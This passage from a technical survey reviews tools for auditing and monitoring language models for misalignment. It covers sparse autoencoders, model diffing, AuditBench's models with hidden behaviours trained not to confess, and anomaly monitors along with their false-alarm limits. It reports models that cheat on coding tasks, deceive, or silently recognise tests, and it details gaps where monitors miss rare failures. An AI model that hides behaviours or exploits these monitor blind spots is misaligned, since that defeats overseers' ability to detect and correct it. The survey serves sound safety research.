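Wang and colleagues at OpenAI partly tested that situation by repeating the ranking with only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to bring out malicious answers. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still among the top 100. Someone reading that list might have become suspicious, but using steering to decide which features mattered would still have required a test for the behaviour.

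The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. The researchers mixed harmful examples into otherwise correct data in different proportions. Misalignment appeared in their evaluations only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature became noticeably stronger when 5% of the data was bad. It was also stronger in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, though other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. A feature chosen for one failure therefore responded to a related one, which is the best evidence so far that such a search could warn of something the evaluations miss, although the researchers already knew which feature to watch.

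Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful data again strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened those related to safety and being an assistant. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The dictionary method therefore works on more than one family of models, at least for this failure.

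### What the investigators already knew

Both searches began with a strong hint. The teams in Anthropic's game knew that the model had a flaw. OpenAI's researchers knew the exact behaviour and had a set of prompts that produced it and a grader that recognised it. They call their study a relatively straightforward audit for these reasons. They add that the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so its effects were bound to be among the largest changes in the model. A company comparing two releases of a commercial model would have to sort through thousands of changes made over months of training.

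Evidence that was easier to gather sometimes suggested the same explanation. When OpenAI rewarded a reasoning model for insecure code or bad advice, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was adopting a "bad boy" persona, so anyone reading it could have guessed that personas were involved. OpenAI's team also found a failure they had not known about, in which a version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. Such answers appeared in their ordinary evaluation, where that model scored 7% for misalignment before any harmful fine-tuning.

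Another rival is model diffing, the comparison of two versions of a model, without an SAE. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues, who gave a language model agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than one that could only prompt the model. *AuditBench* also cites a 2026 paper by Kempf and colleagues titled *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing*.

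### Tools compared on 56 altered models

*AuditBench* is the largest side-by-side test of these tools. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes tests by hardcoding the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, using either conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways.

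The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if one of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

The most successful tools used no activations. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts for the tool. In the table, Petri is an automated auditor whose summaries the agent could read, and honesty steering pushes the activations towards honest answers.

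| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model. They helped most on a model that opposed AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE. Features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 runs on the same model.

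Sometimes the SAE listed a relevant feature and the agent failed to use it. For the model that hardcoded answers to tests, the SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoded answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with other tools and expect it to shrink as agents become more capable. Their agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when they used it, so a current agent might make better use of the same features.

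The benchmark also didn't test the procedure at the start of this section. The SAE tool ran the altered model on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 strongest features on each token, after a language model had filtered out tokens whose features had no common theme. It didn't rank the features by how much they had changed from the original Llama, which is how OpenAI found the toxic persona. Generic prompts are also unlikely to activate a behaviour with a narrow trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. User sampling helped the agent find this behaviour, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, but no tool that reads or alters activations helped.

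The tools' effect depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these cases a naturally misaligned model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues note that flaws from narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than flaws that develop more diffusely.

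### Translating activations into text

The strongest alternatives to dictionaries also read activations without labels, but they return sentences instead of features. An activation oracle is a language model that Karvonen and colleagues trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *AuditBench*, the oracle described the activation at each token five times. It was one of the two best tools that use activations, and it led the agent to the bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with eight for the SAE.

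Anthropic's version needs no questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that resembles an SAE but uses a paragraph of text in place of the features. One copy of the language model receives an activation and writes an explanation of it. A second copy receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

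Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden aim of pleasing reward models. The auditor had no access to the training data, which everyone who solved the original auditing game had relied on. With the method's text explanations, the auditor identified the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic trained both the SAEs and the new method only on general data, so the explanations had no unfair advantage in that respect.

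A success rate of 12% is low, but an operator can repeat an automated audit. Twenty independent attempts would include at least one correct answer about 92% of the time, compared with at most 46% at a success rate of 3%. The operator would then have to test each hypothesis against the model's behaviour to find the correct one.

The company has used the method in checks before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of whether the model would act destructively while writing code, 16% of the explanations suggested that it believed it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems, and below 1% in real conversations. An early version of Opus 4.6 also sometimes replied to English questions in other languages, and researchers used the explanations to help find the training data responsible. This behaviour,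 too, was visible in the replies before anyone looked inside the model.

Interest in whether models recognise tests predates this method. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, names Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests among the cases that shaped his thinking. His team has moved towards problems where researchers can measure whether a method helps make current models safer.

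A serious weakness of text explanations is that they can be wrong. Training rewards an explanation for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being true, and explanations sometimes include invented details, such as a quoted phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. False statements about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors like this one, which can be checked against the text. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them by other means.

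Text explanations also take a lot of compute, because the method writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens each, explaining every activation in a 1,000-token conversation would take 300,000 tokens. A trained SAE can process the same conversation with a small fraction of the compute needed to run the model. An investigator could therefore use a dictionary to search a large collection and generate text explanations only for the few places where the features look suspicious, though none of these studies tested that combination.

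In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining models by breaking them down into components. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that the team needs to investigate real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text works well enough that Anthropic already uses monitors based on it. The team doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

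This is a judgement about where effort will produce useful results soonest, not a measured comparison with dictionaries. But it comes from the team that did the most to promote dictionaries, and it agrees with the audit results for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Goodfire has since questioned whether finding readable components requires a dictionary. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In a preliminary check of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that the positive or negative side of a neuron has one main function in about 90% of cases. Mowshowitz considers the work solid but thinks some people have overstated it, and he cautions that older, much lower estimates are not directly comparable. If the result holds up, an investigator could rank neurons as they would features,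 without training a dictionary.

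## Raising live alarms on activity nobody labelled

An investigator comparing two models can read a hundred features and discard ninety-nine. A live monitor has to raise alarms by itself, one conversation at a time, with no second set of texts for comparison. It can only measure how far a conversation departs from what the monitor's designers expected or from what is normal.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a watchlist of features chosen by their automatic descriptions, such as features for deception or sabotage. The list includes only concepts that somebody foresaw, so it would leave out goblins, which nobody had a reason to include. A watchlist can still catch a related failure by luck, as when OpenAI's toxic persona feature grew stronger in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks.

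A monitor can raise an alarm when a normally silent feature becomes active. The operator runs a large amount of harmless traffic through the sparse autoencoder and lists the features that are never or almost never active. Nobody has to name the behaviour in advance, but the dictionary must have a feature for it, and the reference traffic must not already contain the failure. If the rule is "never active", one unnoticed case in that traffic keeps the feature off the list.

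Some failures combine familiar parts in an unusual way. A customer-service agent may often handle passwords and often write to outside addresses, but almost never do both in one reply. A dictionary of 131,072 features has about 8.6 billion pairs, far too many to give each its own alarm, so detectors for these failures reduce all the features to one measure of distance from normal. People must then foresee the range of harmless combinations well enough to include them in the reference traffic.

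Finally, the monitor can raise an alarm when the SAE rebuilds an activation badly. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that a method which has learned to rebuild normal data from a few basic elements should rebuild anomalies less accurately, or need many more elements. Of the four designs, only this one can work when the dictionary has no feature for the failure, but the alarm comes without a description of what is wrong. People still have to choose the normal data, and an SAE trained on very broad text may rebuild a failure accurately.

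Work on images suggests that the part of the activations an SAE fails to reconstruct is worth monitoring. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026), an established anomaly detector had an average AUC of 0.872 on the original activations and 0.837 on the SAE's reconstructions of them.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine reconstruction error with rarely active features in one score:

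F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ fᵢ(x) log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i was active. A feature active on half of the examples has a weight of zero, one active on 1% has a weight of 4.6, and one active on 1 in 100,000 has a weight of 11.5. A feature that was never active would have an infinite weight, so the formula needs a minimum value for pᵢ.

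They tested the score on a small model trained only on children's stories without typing errors. When 80% of the words in a story contained an error, a threshold two standard deviations above the average for clean text caught 99.8% of the faulty stories and flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. A threshold of three standard deviations caught 88.6% and flagged 0.2%. Errors that frequent are easy to detect, and when only 20% of the words contained one, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text. On Llama 3.1 8B, successful jailbreaks activated more features than failed ones did. But an operator would want to catch both, and so needs to know how many features each activates compared with ordinary prompts.

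### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor watches all 131,072 features, and each one activates wrongly in 1 of 100,000 harmless conversations. A conversation then produces about 1.3 false alarms on average. If the features are independent, the share of harmless conversations with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^131,072 ≈ 73%

Related features tend to activate together in real dictionaries, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer conversations, but the average stays at 1.3.

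To be sure that false alarms occur in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations, the operator has to divide that rate among the features, which allows each one about 8 in a billion. By the method in the first section, confirming a rate that low for one feature takes about 393 million harmless conversations in which the feature is never active. A service with a million conversations a day would need more than a year to collect that many, and someone would have to establish that they were harmless.

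Measuring only the total false-alarm rate is much easier. If the operator fixes the list of silent features and then runs 2,995 new harmless conversations without an alarm, the total is very probably below 1 in 1,000. Getting it that low is harder. Suppose the alarm uses features that were never active in n reference conversations. The expected number of false activations per new conversation is then roughly the number of features that were active in exactly one of the n conversations, divided by n. This is a standard statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate. With 2,000 such features in a million conversations, the operator should expect about one false activation in every 500 new conversations. Whatever the individual rates are, the expected number can't exceed about W/(2.7n), where W is the number of features. In the worst case, reaching 1 in 1,000 takes about 48 million reference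 conversations.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms a day if the monitor checks a million conversations. If ten of those conversations contain the failure and the monitor catches all ten, only about 1% of its alarms are real.

### Grouping features and sorting alarms

Grouping related features turns several alarms about the same thing into one. It also makes false-alarm rates easier to check. With 1,000 groups, each is allowed a false alarm in 1 of a million conversations, and confirming that rate takes about 3 million harmless conversations. But grouping does not make the individual features less prone to false alarms. If a group of 131 features raises an alarm whenever any of them is active, it can raise up to 131 times as many false alarms as a single feature. The operator then has to set higher thresholds, and may then miss weak signals.

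Another option is to count how many normally silent features are active in a conversation and set one threshold on the count. In the example above, if the features are independent, the threshold has to be seven to keep false alarms below 1 in 1,000. A failure that activates only one new feature would go unnoticed, even if that feature is clearly active.

A language model can also triage the alarms before a person reads them. If it dismisses 99% of the 1,000 false alarms and keeps eight of the ten real ones, a person has 18 conversations to read, and almost half of them matter. But if 73% of conversations raise an alarm, the dictionary saves little, because the model still has to process most of the traffic. The operator could then drop the dictionary and run the model on everything.

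The triage model also has to recognise a failure that nobody has described to it. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of written principles and asked them to rate how well conversations followed those principles. Averaged over seven kinds of unfamiliar failure, the version built on Gemma 2 9B caught 13.6% at a 1% false-positive rate, and five other models caught none. This was partly because the models sometimes gave harmless conversations very low ratings, so keeping false positives to 1% required an extreme threshold. These were small models with only general instruction training, and current models would surely do much better. More mistakes are also acceptable in a triage model than in a monitor that judges all the traffic.

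A monitor that judged conversations one at a time would have missed the goblins, because a single goblin metaphor is harmless. The failure was a change in frequency, so the monitor would have had to track how often each feature was active each day. Suppose a goblin feature is normally active in 0.2% of a million daily conversations, or 2,000. Chance would typically move that count by about 45, so a rise to 5,500 would be easy to detect. But a news event or a new group of customers can also change the frequency of many features, so someone has to work out which changes came from the model.

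### Distance from normal without a dictionary

Detecting anomalies without labels doesn't require an SAE. The usual baseline is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation x lies from the average of normal activations:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average activation on normal text and Σ is the covariance matrix, which also appeared in the discriminant method for training a probe. If the activation has only one entry, D is the number of standard deviations between it and the average.

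When an activation has several entries, D also reflects unusual combinations of them. Suppose two entries each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The activation (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, while (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9, although every entry in both is 2 standard deviations from its average. A detector that treats the entries as independent gives both activations a distance of about 2.8.

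The full formula is difficult to apply to a dictionary because Σ has so many values to estimate. It has about 8.6 billion distinct values for 131,072 features, compared with about 6.4 million for the 3,584 entries of an activation in Gemma-2-9B. Treating the features as independent avoids this problem, but the detector then ignores combinations of features, which are the reason for using this design.

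### EleutherAI's comparison

The most direct test of these designs comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained another, such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, judging sentiment and estimating city populations. The set-up comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which used only Alice and Bob. A detector could do well there by noticing that the name had changed, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind.

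The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to distinguish answering correctly from following the faulty rule on hard questions with new names. The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had an average AUC of 0.741 over the tasks that Llama 3.1 8B had learned. Counting the dictionary features that were never active in the reference data gave 0.737, and a Mahalanobis distance that treated the features as independent gave 0.729. The best of these label-free methods on Llama also used raw activations. It compares how isolated an activation is with how isolated its neighbours are, and its AUC was 0.762.

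The dictionary's never-active count also succeeded and failed on the same problems as the Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation of 0.99 between their AUCs across tasks and layers. Both were nearly perfect on addition. On sentiment, the average AUC of all the detectors on Llama was 0.528, although the model had clearly learned the faulty rule. Detection depended on how far apart the average activations for the two kinds of prompt were, relative to the activations' overall spread. When the averages were close together, no method worked well.

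The dictionary was at some disadvantage in this test because its SAE came from the original Llama, before the model learned the faulty rules. Still, EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the overall results discouraging and concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods wouldn't reliably detect. EleutherAI made this work a lower priority.

### A larger test on harmful text

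In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about dictionaries. For each of six language models, they trained an SAE and several detectors on about 206,000 harmless examples, then tested the detectors on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks.

One of the paper's two dictionary methods sorts the harmless examples into 50 to 200 clusters by their features. It keeps only the features that are active most often, and scores a new example by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. The other method adapts the SAE slightly to each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the score. The table gives averages over the five larger models, with recall at a 5% false-positive rate. The Gaussian mixture is a version of the Mahalanobis approach with several centres of normal text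 instead of one.

| Detector | Uses a dictionary | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.893 | 47.7% |
| Gaussian mixture | No | 0.903 | 60.7% |
| Distance from nearest cluster | Yes | 0.904 | 47.2% |
| Reconstruction error within cluster | Yes | 0.909 | 61.5% |
| Supervised probe | No | 0.986 | 94.3% |

The best dictionary method is barely ahead of the best method on raw activations, and which of the two is better varies between models. Both are far behind the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of these harms. A 5% false-positive rate is also much too high for most live monitors.

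One result counts against raising alarms on rarely active features. Ignoring those features improved the cluster method on the two largest models, raising AUC from 0.781 to 0.900 on one and from 0.766 to 0.856 on the other, but made little difference on the other four models. The rare features apparently added more noise than information about these harms.

Chen and colleagues also show that a single threshold can flag harmless examples at very different rates across different kinds of conversation. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold that flagged 5% of harmless examples overall flagged none in 71 of 98 clusters and more than half in seven others. An operator could set a separate threshold for each cluster, but confirming a 5% rate in each would take at least 59 harmless examples per cluster, or about 5,800 in total.

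### Unforeseen failures and harmless novelty

Feng and colleagues came closer to testing unforeseen failures. They trained guard models, which classify whole conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then added the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score, giving it as much weight as possible without lowering recall on familiar harms. The table shows recall at a 1% false-positive rate for the guard model built on Gemma 2 9B.

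| Failure left out of training | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Average | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The distance helped with every failure, but the monitor still missed nearly all the insecure code and most of the deception about tools. The improvement also depended on labels, because the distances were computed from activations of the guard model, which was trained on labelled harms. With activations from the original Gemma, average recall on the seven failures was 32.1%, hardly better than the guard model alone.

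A detector of unfamiliar text also flags unfamiliar text that is harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced this to 7.6% and left recall on the failures about the same. An operator can easily make this correction once they know which harmless text is missing, but a live service keeps receiving new kinds of harmless text.

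Dictionary features did not solve this problem for Chen and colleagues. Their cluster method flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless text from two new sources, depending on the model. On three of the six models, it generally scored harmful text as less anomalous than the harmless text in the test. Adjusting the scores within each cluster reduced false alarms on the new text to at most 4.1%. However, this required labels for 1% of the harmful examples (roughly 3,000) and 1% of the new harmless ones, and an operator facing an unanticipated failure has no such labels.

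No public test shows a dictionary catching an unlabelled failure in live traffic. EleutherAI tested on artificial faults, and Chen and colleagues tested on datasets of well-known harms. Feng and colleagues left realistic failures out of training but didn't test a dictionary. Goodfire's filter for Rakuten worked on real messages, but its developers had trained it on labelled examples of personal data.

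Detection is somewhat easier when each conversation doesn't have to be judged immediately. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports better results from methods that compare a whole batch of new data with the trusted data, without knowing which examples in the batch are anomalous. In the later tests by Johnston and colleagues, the best of these methods had an AUC of 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance applied to one example at a time. An operator could run such a method on each day's traffic, although the alarm would come after the model had acted. Anomalies were also common in EleutherAI's batches but would be rare in real traffic, and *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that methods that cluster activations without labels struggle to isolate rare anomalies.

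## Why a dictionary can miss the unexpected

A dictionary helps with an unforeseen failure only if one of its features responds to the failure and people would recognise the failure from that feature's description. Researchers have found several reasons this may not happen. Some come from particular training methods. Others arise because an SAE learns by reconstructing a model's activations on text in which rare concepts hardly appear.

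### Rare concepts have no feature of their own

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues tested how common a concept has to be before it gets a feature. They searched their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for features matching 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), and counted how often each word occurred in similar training text. A concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency reached roughly 1/N, where N is the number of live features (those that are ever active). The largest dictionary had 34 million features but only about 12 million live ones, so its threshold was close to one occurrence in 12 million tokens. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. By the 1/N rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features before a concept that occurs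 once in a billion tokens was more likely than not to have one.

This is roughly what one would expect from the training objective. Suppose a concept occurs on a share p of tokens and adds a vector of length a to the activation. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises the average squared error by up to

p·a²

Training minimises the average error, so a dictionary with room for M features tends to cover the M concepts with the largest p·a². If all concepts have about the same strength a, those are the M most common. In many large collections, the nth most common item is about 1/n as common as the first, which is known as Zipf's law. If concepts follow Zipf's law, M features would cover concepts down to a frequency proportional to 1/M. Templeton and colleagues suggest this link only as speculation.

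The service in the previous section handles a million conversations a day, ten of which contain the failure. If each conversation has 1,000 tokens and the failure appears on one token in each of the ten, it occurs once in 100 million tokens. A dictionary would need about 100 million live features to have one dedicated to the failure, eight times as many as Anthropic's largest dictionary had. If the failure appears on 50 tokens per affected conversation, 2 million would be enough. A dictionary with 16,384 live features would cover only concepts that occur at least once in about 16,000 tokens, or once in 16 conversations.

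Making the dictionary bigger soon becomes impractical. For Gemma-2-9B, a billion features would require about 7.2 trillion encoder and decoder weights, roughly 800 times as many as the language model has. If the SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, its training data would also have to grow in proportion to the number of features.

Despite this threshold, a dictionary can still capture some rare failures, for two reasons. First, the threshold concerns how common a concept is in the SAE's training text, which can differ from how common the failure is in use. Goblins appear in plenty of ordinary writing, so a large dictionary could well have had a feature for them before OpenAI's models developed the habit. Second, a concept without its own feature can still appear as a combination of other features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large non-capital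 cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. But an investigator who reads feature descriptions one at a time could easily overlook such a combination.

### Training on the right text

One remedy is to train the SAE on text where the rare concept appears often. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. Their dictionaries explained 15–20% more of the variance than general dictionaries of the same size for the same Gemma models, and had features for narrow concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

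An operator doesn't need a ready-made collection of text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with only 9,200 tokens from physics papers, searched a general web collection for similar passages, and fine-tuned an existing SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they gathered. The SAE then covered many more of the rare words in physics papers than it did when fine-tuned on the whole web collection.

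They also tried changing the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, but they used

(1/t) · log[ (1/N) Σ exp(t·Lᵢ) ]

where Lᵢ is the loss on activation i and a larger t gives more weight to the worst-reconstructed activations. If 99 activations have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is 1.04, but this objective is about 4.1 at t = 5. The SAE then has a strong reason to learn whatever the hundredth activation contains. Muhamed and colleagues report that this covers more rare concepts at some cost in precision. In principle it could help without anyone naming a domain, though they used it only after choosing one. An activation can also be hard to reconstruct for reasons that have nothing to do with a rare concept.

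Choosing the domain is hard when nobody knows what the failure will be, but an operator may know where a failure would do the most damage. Suppose all ten daily failures occur in coding sessions, which make up 1% of the traffic. Failures are then 100 times as common in coding sessions as in the traffic overall, so an SAE trained only on those sessions would need about a million live features instead of 100 million.

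### General features with gaps

A larger dictionary also divides concepts more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. An alarm on just one of those eleven features would cover only part of the concept.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's job, so that the general one is inactive where it should be active. The sparsity penalty can cause this by itself. Suppose fraud has the direction (1, 0) and a forged invoice adds (0, 1). Every forged invoice is a fraud, so its activation is (1, 1), while other frauds give (1, 0). Two dictionaries can reconstruct these activations perfectly:

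- The first has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). On a forged invoice both features have a strength of 1, and the penalty, which adds up strength times length, is 2.
- The second has the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its encoder computes the first strength as x₁ − x₂ and the second as x₂, with negative values set to zero. On a forged invoice only the second feature is active, and the penalty is √2, or about 1.4.

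The penalty is the same for other frauds, so training favours the second dictionary, whose fraud feature is zero on every forged invoice. Every alarm the feature raises is correct, and its description is accurate but incomplete, so reading its strongest examples will not show that it misses forged invoices. An operator has to test the feature on each known kind of fraud and add any other features that respond. A dense probe with weights (1, 0) does not have this gap, because it gives both kinds of fraud a score of 1.

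More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 500 million activations, and the smaller training sets often gave less absorption. The example above shows why, because the second dictionary has the lower loss no matter how many invoices the SAE sees.

### Features that drop out when the wording changes

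A feature's sensitivity is the share of its concept's occurrences that activate it. The "living room" feature that missed the French translation is an extreme case of low sensitivity. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to sensitivity within one language, by paraphrasing texts on which a feature was active and counting how often it was still active.

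The study used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each activation. These were trained on GPT-2, a small and old language model, with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. The table shows the average sensitivity of rare features, defined here as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

| Setting | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
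| 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 features | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Dictionary size had little effect on sensitivity, but raising k from 32 to 128 lowered it by almost 15 percentage points. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so choosing k by reconstruction error would have made rare features less reliable. Common features were much more stable, with a sensitivity above 0.95 in the main comparison.

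A paraphrase can make a feature drop out because the dictionary keeps only the k highest-scoring features. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 4.0, 2.5, 1.02 and 1.01. If a paraphrase lowers the third score to 1.00, that feature drops out, although its score has changed by only 2%. Near-ties at the cut-off become more common as k increases, presumably because more features have similar scores lower in the ranking. With k = 128, the two scores on either side of the cut-off differed by less than 0.01 in 54% of cases, up from 10% with k = 32. Features just above the cut-off dropped out under paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

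Huang and colleagues added a training step on pairs of paraphrases that penalises the SAE when a feature active on the original falls below features with similar scores on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts and left reconstruction about the same. A monitor can also use a fixed threshold instead of the ranking, as Tillman and Mossing's did, so that a rise in one feature's score can't make another drop out. Neither change would help much if the paraphrase greatly lowered the feature's own score.

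These figures need two qualifications. Some features detect a particular word or phrasing and should become inactive when a paraphrase removes it. The study also excluded from its averages any features active on fewer than 0.5% of activations, because it had too few examples of them. Most features for unforeseen failures would be in that group.

### How many true features does an SAE find?

Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real language model, so researchers use artificial activations to test whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover known directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. They trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and sparsity, then compared each true direction with the nearest one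 in the learned dictionary.

When every feature was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. In the more realistic test, some features were active on one activation in 16 and others on as few as one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance and still miss nearly all the rare features.

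The TopK result may not hold for larger problems. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests in 768 dimensions with equally common features. With about 3,000 features, the directions a TopK SAE learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but with about 12,000 the average was 0.18. The paper suggests that differences in set-up explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether SAEs recover true features.

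Their main contribution is a training method that does much better. It repeats three steps:

1. For each activation, search for the best sparse set of strengths under the current dictionary, instead of computing them in one step with an encoder.
2. Keep the features this selects, and recompute their strengths without the sparsity penalty, which makes strengths too small.
3. Update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, and penalise features that are active together and have nearly the same direction.

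The first step is Barin-Pacela and colleagues' slow search, which failed to learn good directions once there were thousands of concepts. With the additions, Choi and colleagues recovered nearly all the features in each of 16 artificial settings, including uneven ones. This is the best evidence that poor recovery is a fault of current training methods. But the rarest features in their tests were active on roughly one activation in 2,000, far more often than the failure in the example above. More thorough encoding can also backfire. *SynthSAEBench* describes an SAE with a more flexible encoder that used noise to improve its reconstructions without learning the true features.

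### Scores that random dictionaries can reach

A dictionary's benchmark scores might not show that it has missed most of the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on real activations by holding parts of an SAE at or near random values while training the rest. The table gives their results for one design on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features. The middle columns show how accurately one or five features could classify texts by properties such as topic, sentiment or profession. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's answer, such as a city's country, without altering others.

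| Dictionary | Variance explained | One feature | Five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept close to random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

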